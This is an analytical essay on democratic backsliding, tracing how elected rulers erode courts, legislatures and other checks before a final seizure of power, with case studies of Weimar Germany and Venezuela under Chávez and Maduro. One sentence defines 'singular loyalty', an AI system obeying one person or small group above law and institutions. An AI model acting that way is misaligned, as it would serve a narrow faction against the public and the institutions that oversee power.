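# Gradual erosion of checks as preparation for a sudden seizure of power

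## The two stages, and how they replaced the classic coup

Some elected rulers take full control of a state in two stages. In the erosion stage, they weaken the courts, the legislature, the election authorities and the press over several years, mostly through laws, appointments and referendums. The final step is a single decisive act, such as suspending the legislature, after which no domestic body can lawfully remove or block the ruler. It comes when few bodies remain that could stop it. Some rulers begin to erode the checks on their power but never take the final step, and some attempt the final step with hardly any erosion before it.

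A check is any person or body that can block, delay or punish an act of the executive. A veto player is a person or body that must consent before a decision takes effect. An upper house that must pass a bill is both, while a court that can annul a decree only after it takes effect is a check but not a veto player. Rulers have some standard tools against both. Court packing means changing the size or membership of a court so that the government controls it. An emergency decree is an order with the force of law that the executive issues under crisis powers, without a prior legislative vote. A supermajority is a share of votes above one half, often two thirds. Many constitutions require one for amendments, so a party that holds it can rewrite the rules that bind it.

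The final step is often a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes extra powers, usually against the legislature or the courts. In other cases the step is lawful on paper, because a ruler who already controls the constitutional court can get its approval. Either way, someone has to carry out the order, or at least not resist it. Rulers have long practiced coup-proofing, which makes it hard for the armed forces to act against them. The much newer term "singular loyalty" means that an AI system obeys one person or small group above law and institutions.

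### Bermeo's six forms

Democratic backsliding is the state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Because the term covers everything from military coups to new voter registration rules, Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, made it more usable by dividing it into six forms. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: the open-ended coup, in which soldiers or other state elites oust the executive and set no date for leaving; blatant fraud on election day; and what Bermeo calls the executive coup, a self-coup in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright. She counted five executive coups in the 1990s (Peru in 1992, Armenia and Belarus in 1995, Zambia in 1996, Haiti in 1999) and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

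The remaining forms held steady or grew. Promissory coups, in which the plotters claim to defend democracy and promise early elections, rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. Strategic election manipulation tilts the contest long before polling day, for instance by keeping opponents off the ballot or packing the electoral commission, and rarely involves an obvious breach of the law. In executive aggrandizement, the form closest to the erosion stage, an elected executive weakens checks one by one through legal channels. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that each change comes from a vote or from the decree of a freely elected official, so the executive can claim a democratic mandate for it.

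Ecuador under Rafael Correa is one of her main examples. In 2007 Correa asked voters to approve a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent did. The new assembly forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Voters approved a new constitution in 2008. Changes to party licensing, district boundaries and the allocation of seats weakened the opposition further, while popular redistributive programs reduced poverty. In 2013 Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats. Because the constitution could be amended by a two-thirds vote, the legislature was able to vote in December 2015 to abolish presidential term limits.

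Bermeo concluded that the newer forms are easier to reverse. Gradual change leaves some institutions standing, and those can correct the others. As long as elections remain somewhat competitive, opponents can win power back. Where democracy does break down, the dictatorships that follow have become shorter and milder on average, though she left open whether that trend was related to the change in methods.

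At the end of 2015, she had two recent examples of reversal. In Ecuador, Correa had announced that he would not run again in 2017, and in Venezuela, the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. A decade later, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Ecuador as an electoral democracy but puts Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world. The report comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries from the judgments of more than 4,200 experts.

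### Fewer coups, more erosion

Counts of coups vary with the definition used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, also includes conspiracies and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 281 never got past conspiracy, 408 were failed attempts and 472 succeeded. Slightly more than half of the coups actually launched therefore succeeded. Most coups took place between the 1960s and the 1980s (Pew Research Center, 2017). According to Bermeo's figures, a democracy's yearly chance of suffering a successful coup fell steeply, to nearly zero in the early 2000s, before rising slightly.

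Coups still happen, however. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists military takeovers since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and two in Burkina Faso. So the claim that erosion replaced the classic coup holds better for elected governments from the 1990s to the 2010s than for the world as a whole today.

The usual lists of coups also leave out seizures of power by sitting executives. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) built one of the standard datasets, which they still update. They define a coup as an illegal, open attempt from inside the state to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes a president who closes parliament, because the executive stays in office. A long decline in coups by this measure therefore doesn't show that self-coups, or final steps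 approved by a friendly court, have become rarer.

Erosion is now widespread. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were growing more autocratic in 2025, down from a peak of 50 in 2021, and 18 that were growing more democratic. A country is counted once small yearly losses add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a deep decline has typically taken about a decade. Media censorship is the most common tactic, used in 32 of the 44 countries. The world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but that gap is well within the margin of error, since the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

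The same report gives some evidence on how easily erosion reverses. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of those. Eight of the other 13 entered the list only in the last two editions. This looks worse than Bermeo's forecast, but the list includes only declines still under way. Poland and Brazil left it because they turned around, and Türkiye left because its decline ended in a stable autocracy.

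Erosion can also take much less than a decade. Nord and colleagues count the United States among these faster cases and compare the speed of its democratic decline in 2025 to that of some coups. They find only six larger one-year drops anywhere since 2000, five from military coups and one from Tunisia's self-coup. The U.S. decline came mainly from weaker limits on the president, especially those that Congress imposes, while the electoral scores stayed stable.

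The yearly survey by International IDEA, an intergovernmental institute, also shows a decline, though a more modest one. Its announcement, *Global Democracy Report* (2026), reports that about 57 percent of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025, and that judicial independence was at a 36-year low. More countries declined than improved for the eleventh year in a row. But the survey itself, *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), also records no change in 81 percent of its indicators across all countries, and its preface describes stagnation.

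### Do the indices overstate the decline?

Most of these numbers rest on expert judgment, and some political scientists doubt them. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, used objective indicators instead, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that general pessimism may have led experts to lower their scores, or that leaders may have moved to subtler methods that the objective indicators don't capture. They did not rule out a large decline that only expert judgment could detect, but argued that the existing evidence does not justify asserting one.

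Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the first explanation on V-Dem's own experts. Of the 334 who took part, 88 percent believed that democracy had declined worldwide. Roughly half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the global trend affects experts' judgments of their own countries, those asked about the global trend first should give their own countries lower ratings. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), that group rated the change in their own country's democracy at 0.31 and the other group rated it at 0.35, a difference that chance could explain. But the group asked about the global trend first did rate the quality of local restaurants lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71. Marquardt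 and colleagues conclude that experts keep their general mood out of their judgments about their own subject.

That is only partly reassuring. The range of uncertainty around the democracy result runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. The experiment also tests only a reminder of global decline, while Little and Meng were worried about the belief itself. An expert who has held that belief for years may not change much when a questionnaire mentions it. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, addresses the same worry by using observable features alone to predict the expert-based scores.

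The measured decline also depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight them by population, which shows democracy down 30 percent from its peak in 2003. The unweighted average across countries has fallen only 10 percent since 2012.

Little and Meng's second explanation is the more interesting one for the two-stage pathway, because executive aggrandizement is a subtler method of the kind it describes. An incumbent's vote share does not show whether a court has been packed. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to these measures, notes that subjective measures carry more risk of bias, while objective ones may miss the parts of erosion that are hard to measure. Histories of individual cases partly avoid this problem, because a statute, a decree or a dismissal has a date and a text that do not depend on an expert's judgment.

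### Why the checks give way

The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman compared sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa, along with the United States, and found three mechanisms: polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and abuses committed in small steps.

Polarization makes voters less willing to punish their own side. A voter who dislikes a packed court may dislike the opposition's program more, and surveys have measured how many voters accept such abuses for that reason. Control of the legislature then lets the executive turn support into law. It also removes the check best placed to investigate the executive, and often brings a say over judges and election officials. Incremental abuse also divides and disorients opponents, as Bermeo describes. Changes to district boundaries or registration procedures seem too technical to draw mass protest.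 Judges and journalists have more obvious reasons to protest, but a government can portray them as special interests or remnants of a discredited old order. It can easily portray civic groups with foreign funding as foreign tools. As a result, a different group resists each attack, and the others do not join in.

That explains why the public may not react, but not why a legislature or court would accept a loss of its own power. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, a review of formal work by Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), describes a model by Howell and colleagues (2023) that offers one answer. In the model, an executive asks for wider authority, and a second body, such as the legislature, can refuse. The legislature disagrees with what the executive wants to do in normal times, but would want the executive to act in an emergency such as a war or an epidemic. It has to decide before it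 knows whether an emergency will come. If the two are likely enough to agree later, the legislature accepts a modest expansion.

Before the first expansion, the legislature could have returned policy to the status quo by refusing. After it, a refusal leaves the executive with all the authority it has already won and free to use it in full. Refusing therefore protects less than it did before, and the legislature accepts a further expansion for the same reason it accepted the first. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the legislature would have rejected the total at the start. The model leaves out voters and includes only one body that can refuse, so it is a poor guide to countries where several checks act together. It also describes only the growth of authority, with no final step.

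### When a final step pays

A simple calculation shows why a ruler might still want a final step, and why it might come late. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let V be the ruler's gain if the attempt succeeds, L the loss if it fails (office, liberty, perhaps life), and p the chance of success. On average the attempt pays when pV exceeds (1 − p)L, which comes to the same thing as

p > L / (V + L).

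Suppose that five independent checks each have a one-half chance of blocking the attempt, and that a single block is enough to defeat it. The ruler succeeds only if all five fail, which has a probability of (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. Each check the ruler captures removes one factor of one half, which doubles the chance of success.

| Checks captured | Chance of success | The attempt pays if L is below |
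|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% of V |
| 1 | 6% | 7% of V |
| 2 | 12.5% | 14% of V |
| 3 | 25% | 33% of V |
| 4 | 50% | V |
| 5 | 100% | any amount |

If L is half of V, the threshold is one third. Three captures give the ruler a 25 percent chance, which is too low, and the fourth raises it to 50 percent, so the attempt is worthwhile only after the fourth. Observers watching for a seizure would have seen nothing through the first three captures, although those three were most of the preparation.

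Real checks are not independent. A court ruling can give legislators, officers and officials the cover they need to refuse, and then each of them blocks more often than half the time. Dependence can also help the ruler. If all five checks respond to the same signal, such as what the army does, so that they all block the seizure or all fail, the chance of success is one half whether the ruler has captured none of them or four. Capturing fewer than all five would then not improve the ruler's chances, so the ruler might as well strike early.

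Erosion is also at least partly visible and can alarm the remaining opponents. If four captures alert the fifth check, so that it blocks with probability three quarters, the chance of success falls back to 25 percent and the attempt is no longer worth making. Alarm may also raise L, for instance by making prosecution after a failed attempt more likely. How well warnings work is uncertain. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Miller (2021) in which opposition leaders want office for themselves and so have a reason to raise false alarms. Citizens who know this discount the warning, even when it is true.

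The calculation also holds V fixed, but V is only what the final step adds to the power a ruler already has, and a ruler who has captured four of five checks has a lot. If V has halved by then, the threshold rises from one third to one half, and a ruler with an even chance of success only breaks even.

### Three readings of the sequence

On one reading, erosion prepares for the final step. Capturing checks raises a ruler's chance of success, as in the table, and the ruler acts once that chance is high enough. If so, final steps should come late and meet little institutional resistance, and rulers who act with most checks intact should fail more often. The self-coups in Peru, Guatemala and South Korea can serve as comparison cases, because leaders attempted them without long erosion beforehand.

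Another reading is that erosion replaces the final step. A ruler who can win every vote and every ruling has no need to suspend anything, so V shrinks toward zero. Ecuador up to 2015 and the model of Howell and colleagues both fit this reading. If it is right, the rulers who take the final step should mainly be those whose erosion of checks has stalled, for example after losing an election they expected to win.

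The two stages may also merely share causes. An economic collapse, a war or a bitterly divided electorate can bring to power leaders willing to do both, and can weaken the people who would resist either. Erosion would then often come before a seizure without making it easier. This explanation is the hardest to rule out with a handful of histories, because the same crisis tends to run through both stages. Evidence against it would be a particular court, chamber or commission that the ruler captured during the erosion stage and that later approved the final step, or failed to block it when it could have.

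## Germany, 1930 to 1933: decree rule before the Enabling Act

Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, adopted its constitution in 1919. It ended in March 1933, when the parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. For almost three years before that vote, chancellors from outside the Nazi party had governed largely by emergency decree. The case is a famous example of erosion followed by a final step, but an unusual one, because the politicians who did most of the eroding did not take the final step.

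### How Article 48 worked

The republic had a directly elected president and a chancellor who needed the Reichstag's confidence. Article 48 allowed the president to take the measures needed to restore public order and security when they were seriously endangered, using the army if necessary. To do so, he could suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of mail and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property. The article does not mention legislation, but governments came to treat it as a power to legislate by emergency decree.

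*The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, translated in German History in Documents and Images, contains two safeguards on presidential decrees. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each decree. The president also had to inform the Reichstag without delay, and the Reichstag could annul the decree by a simple majority.

Other articles undermined both safeguards. The president appointed and dismissed the chancellor, and so could choose someone willing to countersign. The president could also dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for any one cause, and an election had to follow within sixty days. If the deputies annulled a decree, the president could dissolve the Reichstag and reissue the decree in a slightly different form. No Reichstag would then sit for two months to annul it again, so the deputies would have risked their seats without stopping the decree. Together with Article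 48, the power of dissolution largely disabled the legislature's check on the president. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, right-wing politicians had intended the presidency as a check on the legislature.

Frequent use of decrees began before 1930. In *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents and historians' judgments, the historian Morsey (2010) counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923. That is more decrees than in the three years before Hitler became chancellor. But the first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, issued the decrees in agreement with the government and parliament, during years of uprisings and hyperinflation. Even so, Morsey thinks they helped get the public used to a Reichstag that stood aside.

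### Decrees in place of laws

In March 1930 a coalition led by the Social Democrats broke up over unemployment benefits. President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired general, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning had no majority, but Hindenburg had already promised to support him with Article 48.

The first test came that summer, over a bill to cover the budget deficit and raise taxes. *July 1930*, part of an online chronology by Weimarer Republik e.V., reports that the Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 to 193 on 16 July and that Brüning's government then put it into force by decree. It was the first time a government had done this with a bill the legislature had voted down. Two days later the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and the government then issued a modified version of the decree.

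The September election made the Nazis the second-largest party. The Communists, the Nazis and the German Nationalists moved to repeal the reissued decree (Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, an index to the Reichstag's records). They could not win without the Social Democrats, who had moved the annulment in July but now feared another election. When Hindenburg signed further austerity decrees in December, the Social Democrats voted against repealing them, because repeal could have led to another dissolution (Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930*). They had won some concessions in return, such as exempting the unemployed from health insurance contributions. From then on, the threat of dissolution was usually enough to keep the Reichstag from repealing decrees.

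| Year | Emergency decrees | Ordinary laws | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 44 | 34 | 41 |
| 1932 | 60 | 5 | 13 |

Many of these decrees dealt with ordinary economic policy. One from December 1931 cut wages by 9 percent, lowered prices and interest rates, ended state aid for housing and banned political uniforms (Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1931*). In September 1932 Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, decreed tax vouchers for businesses and let employers who hired more workers pay lower wages for some hours (Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1932*). The Reichstag met a week later and voted overwhelmingly against Papen, but he had brought a signed dissolution order, and the dissolution stood.

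By then the Reichstag was no longer a veto player in everyday lawmaking. It could still bring down a chancellor, and only it could amend the constitution, by a two-thirds majority. The state governments, the courts and the opposition press were also still in place. Decree rule had made Hindenburg a much more important veto player, since a chancellor without a majority could do almost nothing without his signature.

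### The takeover of Prussia

Papen became chancellor on 1 June 1932, and Hindenburg soon dissolved the Reichstag for an election on 31 July. On 20 July, when no Reichstag was sitting to object, Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state, and took charge of the state himself. Prussia's legislature had been deadlocked since a state election that spring.

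The takeover removed a Social Democratic-led government that controlled the largest police force in Germany. Hitler's cabinet inherited that force six months later. Hermann Göring, one of the few Nazis in the cabinet, took charge of it and used it to arrest thousands of Communists.

A constitutional court ruling of October 1932 let the deposed Prussian ministers keep control of Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, where larger states had more votes. On 6 February 1933, a week after Hitler took office, a second decree transferred those votes to the national government. The jurist Dieter Deiseroth, in an extract that Morsey reprints, calls this a plain violation of the ruling. The Reichsrat later approved the Enabling Act with no votes against.

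The government took control of a particular body, and that body then failed to block the Act. This is good evidence that erosion prepared the final step rather than merely preceding it. It is harder to say how much the Prussian votes mattered on their own, because by late March the national government had put its own commissioners in charge of other states too.

### From Hitler's appointment to the Reichstag Fire Decree

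Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932, and refused again in November unless Hitler could find a majority. In January 1933 the chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and rule for a prolonged period without one, but Hindenburg declined. Papen then persuaded Hindenburg that conservative ministers could restrain Hitler, and on 30 January Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

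The cabinet minutes in Morsey's collection show that those ministers had little desire to protect parliament. On the first day Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the German Nationalists, argued for suppressing the Communist Party because the government could not otherwise reach a two-thirds majority. Hitler was more cautious and preferred an election, because he feared a general strike and thought it impossible to ban the six million people behind the party. The next day Papen suggested deciding at once that this election would be the last and that Germany would never return to parliamentary government, and Hitler promised both.

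On 27 February, six days before the election, the Reichstag building burned. The government blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which Morsey calls the real constitution of the Third Reich. The decree suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 "until further notice", and the police could hold opponents without charge. It also let the cabinet take over the powers of any state government it judged to have failed to keep order.

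The decree depended only partly on the erosion of the previous years. Article 48 had allowed the president to suspend these rights since 1919. The government needed Hindenburg's signature and a police force that would make the arrests, and only the police force owed much to the takeover of Prussia.

Even under these conditions, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent of the vote on 5 March, and 288 of 647 seats. The Communists won 81 seats, but the police arrested their deputies or drove them into hiding. According to the historian Konrad Repgen, this was formally possible because deputies lost their immunity when the president dissolved the Reichstag, and the newly elected ones gained it only when the new Reichstag first met, on 21 March. Without the Communists there were 566 deputies, so the Nazis' 288 seats became a majority. The Reichstag therefore could not free the prisoners or annul the decree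 under which the police held them. Constitutional amendments still required a two-thirds majority, and Hindenburg was still president.

### How the government obtained two thirds

With the German Nationalists, Hitler already had 341 seats, a majority even if every deputy attended. In the debate on the Enabling Act, the Social Democratic leader Otto Wels pointed out that the government could therefore rule strictly according to the constitution. But without the act, Hitler would still have needed the Reichstag to pass ordinary laws and Hindenburg to issue decrees.

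The Enabling Act freed the cabinet from both. The cabinet could pass laws that departed from the constitution, as long as they left the Reichstag and Reichsrat in existence and did not touch the president's rights. The chancellor would sign them instead of the president. The Act was to expire in April 1937, or earlier if another government took office. When Hugenberg asked in cabinet on 15 March whether the president would have a part in these laws, Hindenburg's state secretary, Otto Meissner, answered that this was unnecessary and that Hindenburg would not ask for it.

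A constitutional amendment required two thirds of all deputies (432) to be present and two thirds of those present to vote for it. The arrests lowered the number of likely opponents. Besides the 81 Communists, 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were missing because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Göring suggested in cabinet that the government could also have some Social Democrats removed from the hall.

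The opposition could still have prevented a valid vote by staying away, so the government parties changed the Reichstag's rules of procedure on the day of the vote. Deputies absent without a valid excuse could now be excluded for up to sixty sitting days, and anyone liable to exclusion counted as present. The Nazi deputy who introduced the change said openly that it was meant to make obstruction impossible. The government never had to use the new rules, since 94 Social Democrats came and voted no.

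The deputies voted in a hall full of Nazi paramilitaries. Hitler had ended his speech by leaving them to choose "peace or war". Wels later told a Centre Party deputy that it was good the Centre had voted yes, because otherwise they would not have got out.

The Centre had negotiated for three days. Its chairman, the priest Ludwig Kaas, asked Hitler to preserve the states, the independence of judges, the jobs of civil servants, the churches' treaties and their influence in schools. Hitler put most of these promises into his speech, but the written confirmation that the party expected never came. The party also faced threats. Göring had proposed telling the Centre that all its officials would lose their posts if it refused to support the Act. Kaas warned his colleagues that the government would carry out its plans by other means if the vote failed. Brüning called the Act the most monstrous thing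 ever demanded of a parliament. According to a deputy's notes cited by Morsey, 57 of the party's deputies supported the Act in a trial vote, 9 opposed it and 5 abstained. The minority then gave way, and Brüning voted yes with the rest.

The vote was 444 to 94, with 109 deputies absent, although Deiseroth gives 441 votes in favor. The usual figures let us calculate what would have happened if some deputies had acted differently.

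| What the deputies do | Present | Votes needed | Votes in favor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 538 | 359 | 444 | passes |
| Everyone attends, both left-wing parties vote no | 647 | 432 | 446 | passes |
| As it happened, but the Centre votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | passes |
| The Centre and its Bavarian sister party vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | fails |
| Everyone attends, the Centre and both left-wing parties vote no | 647 | 432 | 373 | fails |
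| The Centre and the Social Democrats stay away | 372 | none | none | too few present under the old rules |

With the Centre's support, the government did not need the arrests to win the vote, and the historian Karl Dietrich Bracher also allows that this is possible. With the arrests, it could have won even if the Centre alone had refused its support. Each measure protected the government if another failed, and the change in the rules protected it against a boycott. The table is based on the assumption that the other parties would still have voted as they did. A refusal by the Centre might well have encouraged the Bavarian party to follow, and 14 of its 19 deputies would then have been enough to block the Act.

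Several historians in Morsey's collection argue that the Act was illegal even under the rules of 1933. Gotthard Jasper argues that the constitution permitted almost any amendment, including one that created a dictatorship, but only through a correct procedure, and that neither chamber was properly composed. The Act also left a check in place, since the president could still lawfully dismiss the chancellor, as Hitler had assured Kaas. This check lasted until Hindenburg died in August 1934 and Hitler combined the offices of president and chancellor.

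### Did decree rule bring down the republic?

Some historians see decree rule mainly as an attempt to manage a parliament that could no longer form majorities. Andreas Rödder, for example, traces it to a wider loss of faith in parliamentary government after years of deadlock. This view fits the period after September 1930 well, because the Nazis and Communists refused to cooperate with other parties, and repealing the decrees would not have produced a coalition able to govern.

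Parliamentary deadlock explains the start of decree rule less well than its continuation. In July 1930 the vote to annul Brüning's decree would have failed if eight deputies had changed sides, and the government had not seriously sought a compromise. The Reichstag was then dissolved, though it could have sat until 1932. The early election made majorities much harder to find, so the deadlock was partly a result of the first decree. Deadlock also cannot explain the Enabling Act, because the government had a majority by then.

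Other historians stress the choices of Hindenburg and the people around him. Hindenburg had wanted a conservative government independent of parliament before the coalition collapsed in 1930. He dismissed Brüning in 1932 while the Social Democrats were still tolerating him, and he could have refused Hitler a third time. Erosion could still have been a cause, since a few men could decide so much because chancellors had come to depend on the president instead of the Reichstag. But this account counts against the idea that decree rule made dictatorship inevitable.

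Historians also disagree about how much the Enabling Act itself added. Georg May argues that Hitler already had the power and the Act contributed little. Heinrich August Winkler agrees that the constitutional state had ceased to exist by then, and thinks the Nazis would have kept power even if the vote had failed. But he argues that the appearance of legality made the dictatorship much easier to build, because it secured the loyalty of most Germans, especially the civil service. Winkler's view better explains why the government tried so hard to win a vote it could have done without.

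Those who eroded the checks and those who benefited overlapped somewhat, since Papen and Hindenburg took part in both stages. But Brüning had used decrees to pass a budget, with no plan to prepare the way for Hitler. Germany therefore fits poorly with a simple model in which the same ruler captures the checks and later decides whether to seize power.

In late 1932 Papen proposed postponing elections indefinitely and suppressing the opposition by force, and Schleicher soon considered a long state of emergency without an elected parliament. The military leadership expected widespread strikes and possibly civil war in response. Neither man went ahead, although both had the decree power and control of Prussia. Hitler had these powers too, along with a mass party and its paramilitaries, and the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act 52 days after he became chancellor.

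## Venezuela, 1999 to 2017: a packed court against an elected legislature

In Venezuela, a single political movement both eroded the checks and took the final step over eighteen years, with the help of the same court, whereas in Germany these were mostly the work of different people. Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, was elected president in 1998 and held office until his death in 2013. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, inherited a Supreme Tribunal of Justice that almost never ruled against the government. After the opposition won control of the legislature in December 2015, the judges took away the legislature's powers in about fifteen months.

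### A new court, filled overnight

Chávez had campaigned to replace the 1961 constitution through a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a new one. The 1961 constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on the idea in January 1999. The rules for electing the assembly dropped proportional representation, so Chávez's supporters won 124 of the 131 seats with roughly 60 percent of the vote. The assembly then declared a judicial emergency and suspended or dismissed hundreds of judges.

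Voters approved the new constitution on 15 December 1999. It abolished the upper house, lengthened the president's term and allowed immediate re-election. It also replaced the old court with a Supreme Tribunal of 20 judges, including a new Constitutional Chamber that could annul laws. Lawyers had wanted a specialized body like this for years, mainly to protect rights. Casal Hernández (2020), in *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela*, doubts that the drafters meant it to serve the president.

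The new constitution required an open selection of judges on merit. But after the referendum, and before the text took effect, the constituent assembly issued a transition decree and provisionally appointed all 20 judges overnight, with no open call and no serious check of their qualifications. The Constitutional Chamber later ruled that sitting judges, including its own members, did not have to prove that they met the constitution's requirements. Soon afterward, in December 2000, the new legislature, the National Assembly, gave the compliant judges twelve-year terms and replaced those who had shown some independence.

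### From 20 judges to 32

This first capture of the court depended on Chávez's coalition staying united, and in 2002 it split. Luis Miquilena, the second most powerful figure in the movement, defected early that year, and many of the judges had ties to him. In April some officers tried to overthrow Chávez, and the full court later dismissed the charges against them.

The split mattered most when the opposition tried to remove Chávez through a recall referendum. The electoral council rejected about 800,000 signatures on the petition. On 15 March 2004 the court's Electoral Chamber, where opposition sympathizers had a majority, restored the signatures. Eight days later the Constitutional Chamber annulled that decision, and the signers had to sign again. The delay helped Chávez, who won the vote in August.

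The ruling party responded with a 2004 law that raised the number of judges from 20 to 32. Two Electoral Chamber judges took early pensions after Chávez's campaign team accused them of wrongdoing. The National Assembly removed Franklin Arrieche, who had helped draft the ruling in favor of the officers, and in 2005 the Constitutional Chamber annulled that ruling too. *Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) reports that six of the Constitutional Chamber's seven judges then supported Chávez, and that the government usually won there by six votes to one.

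The purge then reached the lower courts. A commission of Supreme Tribunal judges dismissed provisional judges without a hearing, and the Constitutional Chamber held that such dismissals required no procedure or stated reasons. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against some of these removals in 2008, the Chamber declared the judgment unenforceable and urged the government to leave the American Convention on Human Rights.

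The 2004 law also made a less conspicuous change, which allowed a simple majority of the National Assembly to appoint a judge if four sessions failed to produce the two-thirds majority normally required. The ruling party still had two thirds of the Assembly when it filled nine seats on the court in 2010, but it lost that majority soon afterward and needed the provision in 2015.

### The last weeks of 2015

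On 6 December 2015 the opposition coalition, the Democratic Unity Roundtable, won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. With that majority it could appoint a new electoral council or start the process of calling a constituent assembly. It could also expect to fill 13 seats on the Supreme Tribunal when the judges' terms ended in December 2016.

Those seats were already vacant, because the 13 judges had retired a year early. Two of them later told a committee of the new Assembly that they had retired under pressure. *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán, 2017), a report for the International Commission of Jurists, dates the court's approval of the retirements to 14 December, but the newspaper article it cites is from 14 October. If October is right, the government had prepared for defeat before the election.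 On 23 December the outgoing majority filled all 13 seats, which would otherwise have come open under the new Assembly, and named several alternates. It had won 98 of 165 seats at the previous election, short of two thirds, so it used the simple-majority rule of 2004.

A week later the Electoral Chamber suspended the results for four deputies from the state of Amazonas and the surrounding indigenous region, three from the opposition and one from the government side. The evidence was a recording on social media in which a state government official supposedly discussed paying voters, but nobody had verified the voices. The judges treated the recording as a publicly known fact that needed no proof, and by mid-2017 they still had not ruled on whether anyone had bought votes.

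The suspension left the opposition with 109 deputies, which was just under two thirds of all 167 seats but just over two thirds of the 163 deputies who could still sit. The opposition therefore lost its supermajority only if the suspended seats still counted toward the total.

### How the contempt doctrine worked

The suspension was formally temporary, but if the Assembly seated the three opposition deputies, it was in contempt of court. The judges used that contempt as a reason to treat all the Assembly's acts as invalid.

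| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 January 2016 | The Assembly swears in the three deputies |
| 11 January | The Electoral Chamber finds it in contempt and voids its acts for as long as they sit |
| 13 January | The Assembly removes them, and the Constitutional Chamber accepts this the next day |
| 28 July | With no ruling on its objections after six months, the Assembly swears them in again |
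| 1 August | The Electoral Chamber again finds it in contempt |
| 2 September | The Constitutional Chamber rules that the Assembly can pass no valid act until it complies |
| 20 March 2017 | The Constitutional Chamber rejects the Assembly's later attempts to comply |

Venezuelan law punished disobedience of the Supreme Tribunal with a fine and provided no penalty that would disable an institution. The March 2017 ruling also made it impossible for the Assembly to end its contempt. The judges now required a special session that only the Assembly's leadership from before the contempt could hold, but the Assembly elects its leaders every year, and new ones had taken over in January.

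The Constitutional Chamber could also block a bill before the president signed it, if he asked the Chamber to review whether it was constitutional. Earlier presidents had rarely requested this review, but Maduro did so systematically. Casal Hernández reports that the Chamber annulled every law the new Assembly sent him, except one on mobile phones and the internet in prisons. In October 2016 the Chamber let Maduro adopt the national budget by decree, without the Assembly.

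### Why the court was worth more in 2015

While the ruling party controlled the legislature, it could often manage without a friendly court. In 2002, for example, the Constitutional Chamber struck down two articles of a decree on farmland. The National Assembly restored them in 2005, and the Chamber did not object. In 2004 the court was useful to the party mainly against particular threats, above all the petition to recall Chávez. The petition was a serious threat, but Chávez still had a popular majority and won the recall vote.

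By 2015 the government had lost both its popular majority and the legislature. Only the court could overrule the Assembly with an appearance of legality, so the government now needed it for almost everything a legislature does. Casal Hernández describes this as a reversal of the court's function, because judges who had spent a decade endorsing what the government and legislature did together now set out to obstruct the legislature.

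The government also had more to lose if the opposition gained control of the court. Three of the 13 vacancies were in the seven-member Constitutional Chamber. If the opposition had filled them, a single defector could have given it a majority there, although 13 of 32 judges would not have been a majority on the full court. The coalition's split in 2002 had already shown that judges appointed as loyalists could change sides.

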